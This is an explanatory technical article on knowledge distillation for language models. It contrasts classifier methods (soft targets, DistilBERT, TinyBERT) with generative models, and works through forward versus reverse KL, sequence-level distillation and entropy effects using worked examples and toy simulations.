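# Knowledge distillation for generative language models: why methods built for classifiers transfer poorly

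## How distillation works for classifiers and for text generators

Knowledge distillation (KD) trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it because large models are slow and expensive to run. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed in 2006 that a small model could learn to imitate an ensemble of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and standard form. Its examples were classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as the digit shown in an image.

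The language models behind chatbots instead generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Distillation is common for these models too, but Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that its standard objectives suit them poorly, and much later work starts from the same premise. That premise combines several objections, and separating them requires some knowledge of what the standard methods do, which is easiest to explain for classifiers.

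### Soft targets and temperature

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them.

Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a label that puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on everything else, so all wrong answers count as equally wrong. Hinton and colleagues observed that a trained model's probabilities are more informative than such labels. A model will rarely mistake a photo of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. They therefore trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

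For each pair of sentences in the MNLI dataset, the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In an invented example of the effect, the correct label is entailment, the teacher's logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 4, 2 and −1, and a half-trained student's are 2, 1 and 1.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
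| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The label loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the correct class, −log 0.576 = 0.55. The teacher loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, −Σ p(k) log q(k), with p for the teacher and q for the student. At a temperature of 1 it comes to 0.68. The usual training objective mixes the two with a weight a between 0 and 1:

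L = (1 − a) × label loss + a × teacher loss

With a = 0.5, the student's loss is 0.61. The gradient determines how training moves each logit. For either loss at T = 1, it equals the student's probability minus the target's. With the label as the target, the gradient is 0.212 for both neutral and contradiction, so training lowers both logits equally. With the teacher's soft targets, it is 0.206 for contradiction but only 0.094 for neutral, because the teacher gives neutral a higher probability. At T = 2, the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities is 0.217 for contradiction and 0.020 for neutral, a ratio of more than ten to one. Raising the temperature makes training depend more on how the teacher ranks the wrong answers relative to each other.

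*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that at T = 1 the mixture equals the cross-entropy against a blend of the label and the teacher's probabilities, here 0.938, 0.059 and 0.003. This no longer holds at other temperatures, because the two losses use different softmaxes. Raising the temperature also changes the relative size of the losses, since the gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues compensated by multiplying the teacher loss by T², and they generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. They also showed that at very high temperatures the method amounts to minimizing the squared difference between teacher and student logits, after subtracting the mean from each set. Caruana's group had matched logits this way earlier.

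On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained on the large network's soft targets, at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one bias term that kept the probability of "3" too low, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

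They got a similar result on speech recognition. An ensemble of ten networks classified slices of audio with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one network, and a single distilled network reached 60.8%. That classifier had 14,000 output labels, which is relevant to the later discussion of vocabularies.

### What the BERT-era methods matched

The next methods were developed for language models that process text but don't generate it. One such model, BERT (2018), is an encoder that reads a whole passage at once, in both directions, and produces a vector of numbers (a hidden state) for every token at every layer. Its main pretraining task is to fill in masked words. To use it for a task such as sentiment classification, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the resulting model on labeled examples. The usual benchmark was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding datasets,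 nearly all for classification.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, halved the number of layers from twelve to six. They copied every second layer of the teacher into the student, then trained the student with three losses. The first matched the teacher's output probabilities for masked words, the second used cosine distance to align the direction of the student's hidden states with the teacher's, and the third was the ordinary masked-word loss. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE's development sets against BERT's 79.5, with 40% fewer parameters. When the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, starting from random weights lowered the score most (3.69 points), followed by dropping the teacher's probabilities (2.96) and the cosine loss (1.46). So a good part of the teacher's contribution came from the copied weights, before the student was trained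 to imitate its outputs.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, added a loss on intermediate layers to the mixed objective above. This loss matched the student's hidden states to the teacher's only at the special token that BERT places at the start of each input, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. A six-layer student learned to match the teacher's layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, or layers 7 to 11 in a variant. On MNLI, the mixed loss alone did not improve the student's accuracy (80.2%, against 80.4% for fine-tuning without a teacher), but adding the intermediate-layer loss raised it to 81.5%. The teacher scored 83.7%.

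In *TinyBERT*, Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019) went further and trained the student to match the teacher's embeddings, the hidden states of every token, the logits, and the attention maps, which are tables of scores for how strongly each token's representation draws on every other token's. Where the student's vectors were narrower than the teacher's, a learned linear map converted them to the teacher's width. The team distilled first on general text and then on each task, enlarging the task's training set by swapping words in its examples. Their six-layer student averaged 79.4 on the GLUE test sets, and its teacher averaged 79.5. The added examples mattered a great deal. Without them, a four-layer student's average on a set of development tests fell from 75.6 to 68.4, a larger drop than without the attention maps (71.0).

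Matching layer to layer requires choosing which teacher layer each student layer should copy. *MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) avoided this choice by using only the last layer. Its student matched that layer's attention distributions and value relations. Values are the vectors that attention mixes together, and value relations are the dot products between the values of every pair of tokens. The size of the resulting table depends only on the length of the text, so teacher and student can have vectors of different widths.

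These comparisons slightly overstated the benefit of distillation, because running the teacher takes computing time that could have gone to training the student on more text. *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget* (Bui, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gave all methods the same training time. A six-layer model with no teacher averaged 77.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for plain output matching, 78.5 for MiniLM's method and 78.8 for TinyBERT's. So for encoders with plentiful data, only hidden-layer matching was clearly worth the computing time. *GoiBERT* (2026) still uses it, training a pair of compact Vietnamese encoders to match a larger teacher's hidden states and attention.

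### What changes when the model writes

Most current language models are decoder-only. Such a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far (together, the prefix). It selects one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats. Each step is a classification in the sense above, so soft targets can be used with the same mathematics.

The most obvious difference between classifiers and text generators is the number of classes, but that alone probably doesn't explain why distillation methods transfer poorly from one to the other. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and that of Google's Gemma 3 models has 262,144, according to *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026). Distillation worked with 14,000 speech labels, and DistilBERT's student matched probabilities over BERT's entire vocabulary. Those probabilities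 also had long tails. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ...", Sanh and colleagues found two strong candidates, *day* and *life*, and many weaker but valid ones.

But developers used DistilBERT by adding a classification layer and fine-tuning it, not by sampling words from it, so a little misplaced probability on a bad word did no direct harm. A text generator samples from its distribution at each step, perhaps hundreds of times per response. If 1% of its probability is on bad tokens at every step, a response of 200 sampled tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad token.

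The steps also depend on each other. If cₜ is the prefix at position t, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | cₜ)

A classifier's output doesn't affect its input, but each token a text generator produces becomes part of the prefix for the next step. An odd token early in a response is therefore part of the input for everything after it. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between the prefixes a model is trained on and the ones it generates.

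A prompt for a text generator also seldom has a single right answer, whereas a pair of MNLI sentences has one label. "Suggest a name for a bakery" has thousands of good responses with hardly a word in common, and even the answer to a factual question can be phrased in many ways.

### Three ways to train on text

How a student can learn from a teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs and internal states the trainer can access. Gu and colleagues define black-box distillation as having access only to the text the teacher generates, which is the normal situation with a commercial model. In white-box distillation, the trainer can also use the teacher's output probabilities or hidden states. Work such as *ARKD* (2026) makes the same distinction.

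The formulas below largely follow *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023). D stands for a fixed set of prompts and responses, p for the teacher, q for the student and E for an average.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no teacher. It raises the student's probability for each token of the given response:

SFT loss = E over (x, y) in D of Σₜ −log q(yₜ | cₜ)

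Supervised KD, also known as word-level or token-level KD, keeps the fixed text but replaces the single correct token at each position with the teacher's whole distribution. It needs white-box access:

Supervised KD loss = E over (x, y) in D of Σₜ KL(p(· | cₜ) || q(· | cₜ))

Agarwal and colleagues also divide by the length of the response. Sequence-level KD (SeqKD) is SFT on responses ŷ that the teacher has written, and black-box access is enough for it:

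SeqKD loss = E over x in D, with ŷ from the teacher, of Σₜ −log q(ŷₜ | ĉₜ)

where ĉₜ is the prompt plus the earlier tokens of ŷ.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric. The version in supervised KD is the forward KL:

KL(p || q) = Σₖ p(k) log (p(k) / q(k))

Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the student's distribution:

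KL(q || p) = Σₖ q(k) log (q(k) / p(k))

For the MNLI example at T = 1, forward KL is 0.28 and reverse KL is 0.64. The gap comes mostly from contradiction, to which the student gives 21% and the teacher 0.6%. Contradiction contributes 0.76 to reverse KL, and the other two classes sum to less than zero. In forward KL, the contradiction term is close to zero, and the misplaced probability raises the divergence only indirectly, by lowering the student's probability for entailment. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot match it.

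Minimizing the classifier's teacher loss is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that soft-target cross-entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, and the entropy does not depend on the student. In the example, the cross-entropy of 0.68 is the sum of an entropy of 0.40 and a forward KL of 0.28. If the teacher's responses are random samples, SeqKD's average loss also differs from the forward KL between whole responses only by a constant. Supervised KD on human text approximately minimizes forward KL too, provided that the teacher's distribution resembles that of the people who wrote the text. Gu and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it explains why they could object to both methods at once.

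### Kim and Rush: from words to sequences

Kim and Rush (2016) were the first to apply distillation to machine translation, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Their models were recurrent networks, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation word by word. For English to German, the teacher had 221 million parameters and the main student had 84 million.

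They began with the word-level method, training the student to match the teacher's distribution at each position of the human translation, and weighted the label loss and teacher loss equally. They tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and 1 worked best, whereas the digits experiment used 20. A plausible reason for the difference is that a distribution over next words is usually soft already.

Word-level matching passes on local preferences only. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete translations, since a wrong word at test time affects the words after it. The loss they wanted was

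−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x), summed over every possible sequence y.

This sum is intractable because, with their vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10¹¹⁷ sequences of 25 words. They therefore put all of the teacher's probability on its most likely translation, which makes every other term in the sum zero. Finding that translation is also intractable, so they approximated it with beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step (five, in their case). If ŷ is the translation that beam search returns, the sum becomes −log q(ŷ | x), the ordinary training loss on one sentence. The method therefore amounts to translating the training set with the teacher and training the student on the result.

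Kim and Rush conceded that this "seems like a poor approximation". They found that the output of a beam of size 1, which takes the most likely word at each step, accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability for English to German and 2.3% for Thai to English. Keeping the best five candidates would have raised the figures only to 2.8% and 3.8%.

Sequence-level KD still improved the student's translations as measured by BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences between a translation and a human reference. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, the 84-million-parameter student's English-to-German score rose from 14.7 to 18.9. That is a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 0.7 for word-level KD. The student also beat its teacher's greedy score of 17.7, and it ran about ten times faster than the teacher did with beam search, for similar quality.

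Much of the 4.2-point gain came from making good translations easier to find, since SeqKD added only 1.4 points (from 17.6 to 19.0) when both versions of the student used beam search. The student assigned 0.9% of its probability to its greedy output before SeqKD and 16.9% afterwards. Meanwhile, its perplexity on the human translations, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. Kim and Rush's explanation is that the student stops using parameters to model the full space of translations and concentrates on the region around the teacher's most probable one. On the smaller Thai dataset, SeqKD beat word-level KD with greedy decoding (12.8 against 11.8) but scored slightly lower with beam search (13.4 against 13.6), and a combination of the two beat both.

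Later work on translation fits this account. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 105 papers and found that teacher and student had the same number of parameters in almost half of them, so compression cannot be the purpose there. Distillation serves in part to make the target text less varied, which gives the student a simpler function to learn. *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?* (2024) likewise argues that sentence-level distillation does better in complex settings, and that token-level distillation, which has a more demanding target, suits simple ones.

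### Why translation suits the shortcut

Translation is close to the best case for SeqKD. The source sentence fixes the meaning, so most of the probability that SeqKD discards belongs to near-paraphrases of the sentence it keeps, and a student that learns one of them has learned most of what matters. BLEU also measures closeness to a reference, so a student's score doesn't improve if it can express the same meaning in several ways.

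The probability of any single output also falls with length. If a teacher gives its chosen token a probability of 84% at each of 25 steps, the complete sentence has a probability of 1.3%, the figure that Kim and Rush measured. At the same 84% per token, a 200-token response has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁵. For open-ended instructions the probability is even lower, because at many points several continuations are equally good.

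For a prompt like the bakery one, the discarded responses differ in substance from the one the student imitates. From a single sample per prompt, the student learns that one name was acceptable, but not what makes a name acceptable. However, a user wants one good answer, and a student that reliably produces one has arguably learned enough. With a large and varied set of prompts, the student may also learn the teacher's habits from one answer to each. The single response's tiny share of the probability therefore proves that SeqKD discards information, but experiments are needed to show whether instruction following requires that information.

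### Three separate claims

"Distillation transfers poorly to text generators" can mean at least three things, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim about the loss comes from Gu and colleagues, who accept forward KL for classification, where the teacher's distribution has few peaks. They argue that an open-ended prompt gives it far more peaks than a small student can represent, and that a student trained to cover them all places probability on text the teacher would almost never write. They propose reverse KL instead. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that reverse KL has since gained favor in language-model distillation, but criticizes it for staying low when the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens badly. If the claim about the loss is right, switching from forward to reverse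 KL should improve the student even with the same models and training text.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the fixed training text. Supervised KD and SeqKD both train the student on prefixes it did not write, but in use it must continue from its own. They proposed on-policy distillation, in which the student writes responses during training and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. Forward KL can be computed on any text, so one can test their explanation by keeping that loss and changing only who writes the prefixes. MiniLLM's method changes both, so we cannot tell from its results alone which change matters.

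The techniques that did the most for BERT train the student to match the teacher's hidden layers. Developers build classifiers on top of an encoder's hidden states, so those states are more or less its output. In a generator, hidden states are an intermediate step in computing the next token's logits, and a student may reproduce them fairly well on average and still get the logits wrong. Patient KD's choice of a single position to match also has no obvious counterpart, because a generator predicts a token at every position. In an early experiment, Kim and Rush pretrained their student to reproduce the teacher's top hidden layer, but they got results comparable to standard distillation and dropped the idea. Researchers are still studying the approach, as in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026). A fair test of hidden-layer matching in generators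 would add a hidden-layer loss to a decoder student that already learns from its teacher's outputs, and compare it with a second student trained without that loss using the same amount of computation.

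## Mathematics and simulations of what the loss asks of a small student

Gu and colleagues attributed the problems with distilling text generators to the loss, while Agarwal and colleagues put more emphasis on the training text. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the two explanations are connected.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum:

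log (p(y | x) / q(y | x)) = Σₜ log (p(yₜ | cₜ) / q(yₜ | cₜ))

The forward KL between whole responses is the average of the left-hand side over responses sampled from the teacher. On the right, the term for position t depends only on the prefix cₜ and the token yₜ, so later tokens average out. For a given prefix, averaging over the teacher's next token gives Σₖ p(k | cₜ) log (p(k | cₜ) / q(k | cₜ)), which is the forward KL between the two next-token distributions. That leaves an average over prefixes, which also come from the teacher:

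KL(p(· | x) || q(· | x)) = E over y from p of Σₜ KL(p(· | cₜ) || q(· | cₜ))

Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL, with prefixes from the student:

KL(q(· | x) || p(· | x)) = E over y from q of Σₜ KL(q(· | cₜ) || p(· | cₜ))

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, conclude that choosing a direction for the KL between whole responses also determines whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. Defining the loss token by token lets the trainer make the two choices separately. For example, forward KL on student-written prefixes is a usable loss, although it doesn't equal the forward or the reverse KL between whole responses.

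| Method | Author of the prefixes | What the loss amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised KD on human text | People | Forward KL between whole responses, if people and teacher write alike |
| Supervised KD on sampled teacher text | Teacher | Forward KL between whole responses |
| SeqKD on sampled teacher text | Teacher | The same forward KL plus the teacher's entropy |
| SeqKD on beam-search output | Teacher | Forward KL from a teacher with only one response per prompt |
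| Reverse KL on student text | Student | Reverse KL between whole responses |

Supervised knowledge distillation on human text uses the right loss term at each position but weights prefixes by how often people write them. A student could match the teacher perfectly on every prefix people write and still differ from it on prefixes that only the teacher would write.

SeqKD on text sampled from the teacher trains the student on the right prefixes, but with one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full distribution, so the estimate is noisier. Beam search changes the target from the teacher's distribution to a single response. Kim and Rush mentioned sampling from the teacher as an alternative, but found that beam search worked well enough.

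### A teacher with two answers

Suppose a teacher answers a prompt with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The student is so limited that it must choose its second word without considering the first. It says "New" with probability a (otherwise "Los") and "York" with probability b (otherwise "Angeles").

Forward KL is lowest when the student matches how often the teacher uses each word, so a and b are both 0.5. The student then produces all four word pairs equally often, and half of its output is nonsense. Reverse KL is infinite if the student gives any probability to "New Angeles" or "Los York", because the teacher never produces either. To avoid both pairs, a and b must both be 1 or both be 0, so the student produces only one city.

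| | New York | Los Angeles | New Angeles | Los York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Student, reverse KL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum of each loss is log 2 (about 0.69). For forward KL, the two real cities contribute 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25) each. For reverse KL, the single term is 1 × log(1/0.5). The chain rule splits each loss into a part for each word. The forward-KL student matches the teacher's distribution over the first word exactly and incurs the whole log 2 on the second. The reverse-KL student incurs it all on the first word, because it never generates "Los". Each student's loss would be infinite if measured with the other's KL.

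Researchers call the first behavior mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. Gu and colleagues argue for reverse KL on the grounds that a user would prefer the mode-seeking student.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains why the forward-KL student can't do better. Its formula splits the forward KL of a model that predicts words independently into the errors in each word's own distribution and the total correlation, which measures how much the words depend on each other. In the example, the errors are zero and the total correlation is log 2, which training can't remove.

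Real diffusion language models have this handicap when they fill in several words at once, because they choose each word independently. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives "New City" as a possible result when the valid answers are "New York" and "Mexico City". *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar error, "San York", from a model that produces valid names when it writes one word at a time. Since the same network has learned which words go together, the error comes from how it produces its output.

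A decoder-only student writes one word at a time, and even a tiny one could learn that "York" follows "New". For such students, the example is only an analogy for harder connections they can't represent, perhaps between an assumption at the start of an answer and a conclusion 200 tokens later. How often small students fail this way has to be measured.

The damage also depends on the decoding method. If the teacher assigned 60% probability to "New York" and 40% to the other city, the forward-KL student would still produce nonsense in 48% of its samples, but greedy decoding would give "New York" every time. Greedy decoding can also fail. If the teacher assigns 40% to "New York" and 30% each to "San Diego" and "San Jose", the student's most likely first word is "San" and its most likely second word is "York", so greedy decoding produces "San York".

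A classifier with three labels avoids most of this, because three logits can represent every possible distribution over the labels for any one input. A small classifier may still be unable to get the distribution right for all inputs, and forward KL then makes it spread probability across labels. This can lead to a wrong answer, but since the classifier outputs a single label, it can't produce a combination that doesn't exist.

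### When the direction matters

Both divergences are zero when the student equals the teacher, and Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, built an objection on this fact. The usual picture of mode-covering and mode-seeking, they argued, assumes continuous distributions and a student with a single peak. A language model's next-token distribution is discrete, and a softmax can have as many peaks as it needs. They derived the gradient of each loss with respect to the student's logit for token j:

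Forward KL: qⱼ − pⱼ

Reverse KL: qⱼ × (log(qⱼ / pⱼ) − KL(q || p))

The gradients of forward KL and reverse KL are each zero for all tokens only if the student matches the teacher. In toy runs from the same starting point, the student reached the teacher's distribution within 200 epochs under both losses, whatever the shape of that distribution. Forward KL first fit the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, while reverse KL first fit those with low probability.

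The MNLI example from the previous section, whose half-trained student gave contradiction far too much probability, illustrates the difference.

| Gradient at T = 1 | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Reverse KL | −0.61 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

Reverse KL lowers the logit for contradiction three times as strongly and barely changes the logit for neutral, although the student's probability for neutral is also too high.

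Wu and colleagues' proof treats each next-token distribution separately, as if the student could set its logits freely for every prefix, but a real student must produce them all from one set of weights. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* makes this objection and adds that a large vocabulary slows training. In its simulation, a student with unconstrained logits learned a fixed, heavy-tailed distribution. With 1,000 classes, the two losses gave similar results by epoch 300. With 50,000, reverse KL converged much faster. The paper attributes this to the factor qⱼ in the reverse-KL gradient, which suppresses updates for tokens to which the student already assigns negligible probability. The simulation supports only a claim about speed, because its student could have matched the teacher under either loss.

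Zucchet and Linderman note that if q is close to p, log(qⱼ / pⱼ) is approximately (qⱼ − pⱼ) / qⱼ, which turns the reverse-KL gradient into the forward one. The direction of the KL divergence therefore doesn't matter for a student that starts close to the teacher and can match it, as long as the prefixes are the same under both losses.

The student is "close" to the teacher here only if the ratio qⱼ / pⱼ is near 1 for every token. Suppose the student gives a probability of one in a thousand to a token for which the teacher's probability is one in a million. This adds almost nothing to the forward KL, but the reverse-KL gradient for that token is about seven times the forward one. The average KL can be low even when there are many such tokens, and a student will eventually sample one of them over a long response.

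### Forward KL makes the student less certain

Entropy, −Σₖ p(k) log p(k), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. Zucchet and Linderman proved that at an optimum of forward KL, averaged over the training prefixes,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

In the two-city example, the student spreads its probability evenly over four pairs and the teacher over two, so log 4 = log 2 + log 2.

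The proof starts by multiplying all the student's logits z by the same number, which is equivalent to changing its temperature. At an optimum, a slight change of this kind can't lower the loss, so the average logit must be the same whether the tokens come from the student or the teacher. A token's log probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, so the student's average log probability must also be the same for its own tokens as for the teacher's. With the sign reversed, the average over the student's tokens is its entropy, and the average over the teacher's tokens is its cross-entropy with the teacher, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

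This holds when the student has a softmax output and a last layer that training can rescale, as standard language models do, and training has reached a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. The student can be far from the teacher, and the prefixes can come from any source as long as their distribution stays fixed. The result holds on average, so the student can still be more certain than the teacher on some prefixes. It also compares the student only with the teacher, so a student's entropy can fall during training with forward KL if it started out much higher than the teacher's.

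The identity also covers ordinary training on text, where the implicit teacher is the process that produced the text. A fully trained model's entropy should then equal its training loss, and Zucchet and Linderman checked this on released language models. They conclude that models trained this way leak probability onto text outside the data. That is plausible, but the identity gives only the amount of extra entropy, and it would hold equally well if a student spread its probability too evenly over several good tokens.

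For SeqKD with beam search, the implicit teacher has only one response per prompt, so its entropy is zero. The student's entropy on the training data then equals its remaining loss. This fits Kim and Rush's finding that SeqKD strongly concentrated the student's probability on its top translation.

### Reverse KL can do the same

No such identity exists for reverse KL in general. One can write it as two terms:

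KL(q || p) = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k) − (student's entropy)

The first term is low when the student favors tokens that the teacher finds likely, and the second is low when the student's distribution is spread out. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) likewise describes two competing forces in training with reverse KL. The first usually dominates, but the second dominates when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, because no token is then much better than any other.

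Zucchet and Linderman studied this balance in a toy language model. Each context has a fixed random vector of 128 numbers, and the student is a single matrix that maps this vector to logits for a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The teacher is a separate random distribution for each context. By default there are 2,048 contexts, far more than one matrix can fit exactly. The task gets harder with more contexts or with higher teacher perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens over which the teacher spreads its probability.

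With few contexts, both losses produced students with almost the same entropy as the teacher. As the task got harder, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL left it with less, until the student's entropy abruptly rose above the teacher's there too. In the limit of a nearly flat teacher, the two losses become the same least-squares problem. In that limit, with 2,048 contexts, the student's entropy ends up 94% of the way from the teacher's to the maximum.

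A small change to the two-city example has the same effect. Let the teacher itself produce a wrong pair some of the time, divided equally between "New Angeles" and "Los York". The forward-KL student is wrong half the time regardless. For reverse KL, the best possible student is as follows:

| Teacher's wrong pairs | Student's wrong pairs | Teacher's entropy | Student's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
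| 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 38% | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.19 | 1.39 |

Once the teacher is wrong more than about 12% of the time, the reverse-KL student no longer favors either city and behaves exactly like the forward-KL student. Reverse KL keeps a weak student from producing nonsense only while the teacher's distribution clearly separates good answers from bad. Zucchet and Linderman doubt that this matters much in practice, because distillation is unlikely to help in such hard cases and because average entropy did not rise when they trained language models with reverse KL. They do expect entropy to rise on some individual prefixes.

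Reverse KL can also make a student too certain. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* splits the loss into one part for a target token and another for the remaining tokens. The second part is multiplied by the student's total probability for the remaining tokens, so the student can shrink it by moving probability to the target, without learning anything about the others. In the MNLI example, if a student already gave entailment the teacher's probability of 0.876 but divided the rest equally between the other labels, the gradient on entailment would still be −0.09, and training would push its probability above the teacher's.

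Trainers can also mix forward and reverse KL. In the toy model, as the mix shifted from forward to reverse, the student's entropy fell smoothly when measured early in training, but dropped suddenly at some point in the shift when measured at convergence. Computing the loss on only the k most likely tokens, a common way to save memory, also changed the entropy. The effect depended on whether the teacher's or the student's top k tokens were used, and on whether the loss kept the leftover probability as an extra category or ignored it.

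### Fitting one Gaussian to several

The standard illustration of the two directions comes from statistics and uses Gaussians (bell curves). Gu and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture with several peaks. The curve spread across all the peaks with forward KL and centered on the largest one with reverse KL.

If a teacher has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, forward KL makes the student cover both by matching the mixture's overall mean and variance. The student's most likely value is then 0, which the teacher almost never produces, and its standard deviation is about 3. About 52% of the student's samples fall more than three peak standard deviations (1.5) from both peaks, compared with 0.3% of the teacher's. Reverse KL instead puts the student on one of the peaks, with a loss of about log 2, as in the cities example.

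This picture depends on the student having only one peak, as Wu and colleagues objected. Zucchet and Linderman also consider Gaussians a poor stand-in for language models, because Gaussians are continuous and involve no neural network. They hope their toy model will replace the Gaussian one.

Gaussians can still show the effect of changing the teacher instead of the loss. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) used forward KL throughout. The true distribution was a grid of eight separate Gaussians, while the teacher had four Gaussians and the student had one. Cha and Cho made the teacher more selective by raising its four weights to the power of 100 and rescaling them. The original weights were 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33, so almost every sample then came from the last component.

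Cha and Cho measured the students' precision and recall. Precision is the average log probability of the student's samples under the true distribution, and recall is the average log probability of true samples under the student. A student trained directly on the true distribution had a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64. For the selective teacher's student, precision rose to −0.70 and recall fell to −42.45. Forward KL produced a mode-seeking student because the teacher had already dropped most of the modes.

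They repeated the experiment with language models, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher from scratch on ten million texts from this model. They then sampled ten million texts from the teacher at each of four temperatures and trained a new 135-million-parameter student on each set.

| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
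|---|---|---|
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model | −5.60 | −4.01 |

A more selective teacher again raised precision and lowered recall. Cha and Cho changed only the teacher's temperature, which gives the student a narrower distribution to imitate. The good results Hinton and colleagues got with high temperatures don't contradict this, because they applied the temperature to both models. A student that matched the teacher at a temperature of 20 would also match it at 1.

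Cha and Cho's recall is, up to a constant, the negative of the forward KL from the true distribution. Their precision is the negative of the first term of reverse KL, so it leaves out the entropy term that rewards variety. A model that always produced the single most probable text would therefore get the highest possible precision. Gu and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice, when small students got high scores from the teacher for degenerate text such as repeated phrases. Cha and Cho also sampled all students at a temperature of 1. Sampling the directly trained student at 0.8 might have raised its precision too, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the gain requires distillation. They caution that their experiment covers pretraining and that instruction tuning needs its own test.

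In the two-city example, training only on the teacher's most likely answer solves the problem that reverse KL was meant to solve. If the teacher slightly prefers New York, that answer is always New York. Even the handicapped student can copy this perfectly, so the forward KL to this narrower target is zero. If SeqKD instead samples the teacher's answers over many similar prompts, the student again produces four pairs. The advantage of reverse KL over SeqKD may therefore depend on how the trainer decodes the teacher's text.

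### What the simulations leave out

In the simulations with Gaussians or single distributions, the student never continues its own text. Nor does it in Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, though they argue that this omission matters little because of how developers train real models. When the student writes the training text, changing its weights changes both the loss at each token and which prefixes come up. Most implementations ignore the second effect because estimating it takes a lot of compute and the estimates are noisy. The gradient then accounts for each token's own divergence but not for the token's effect on divergence later in the text.

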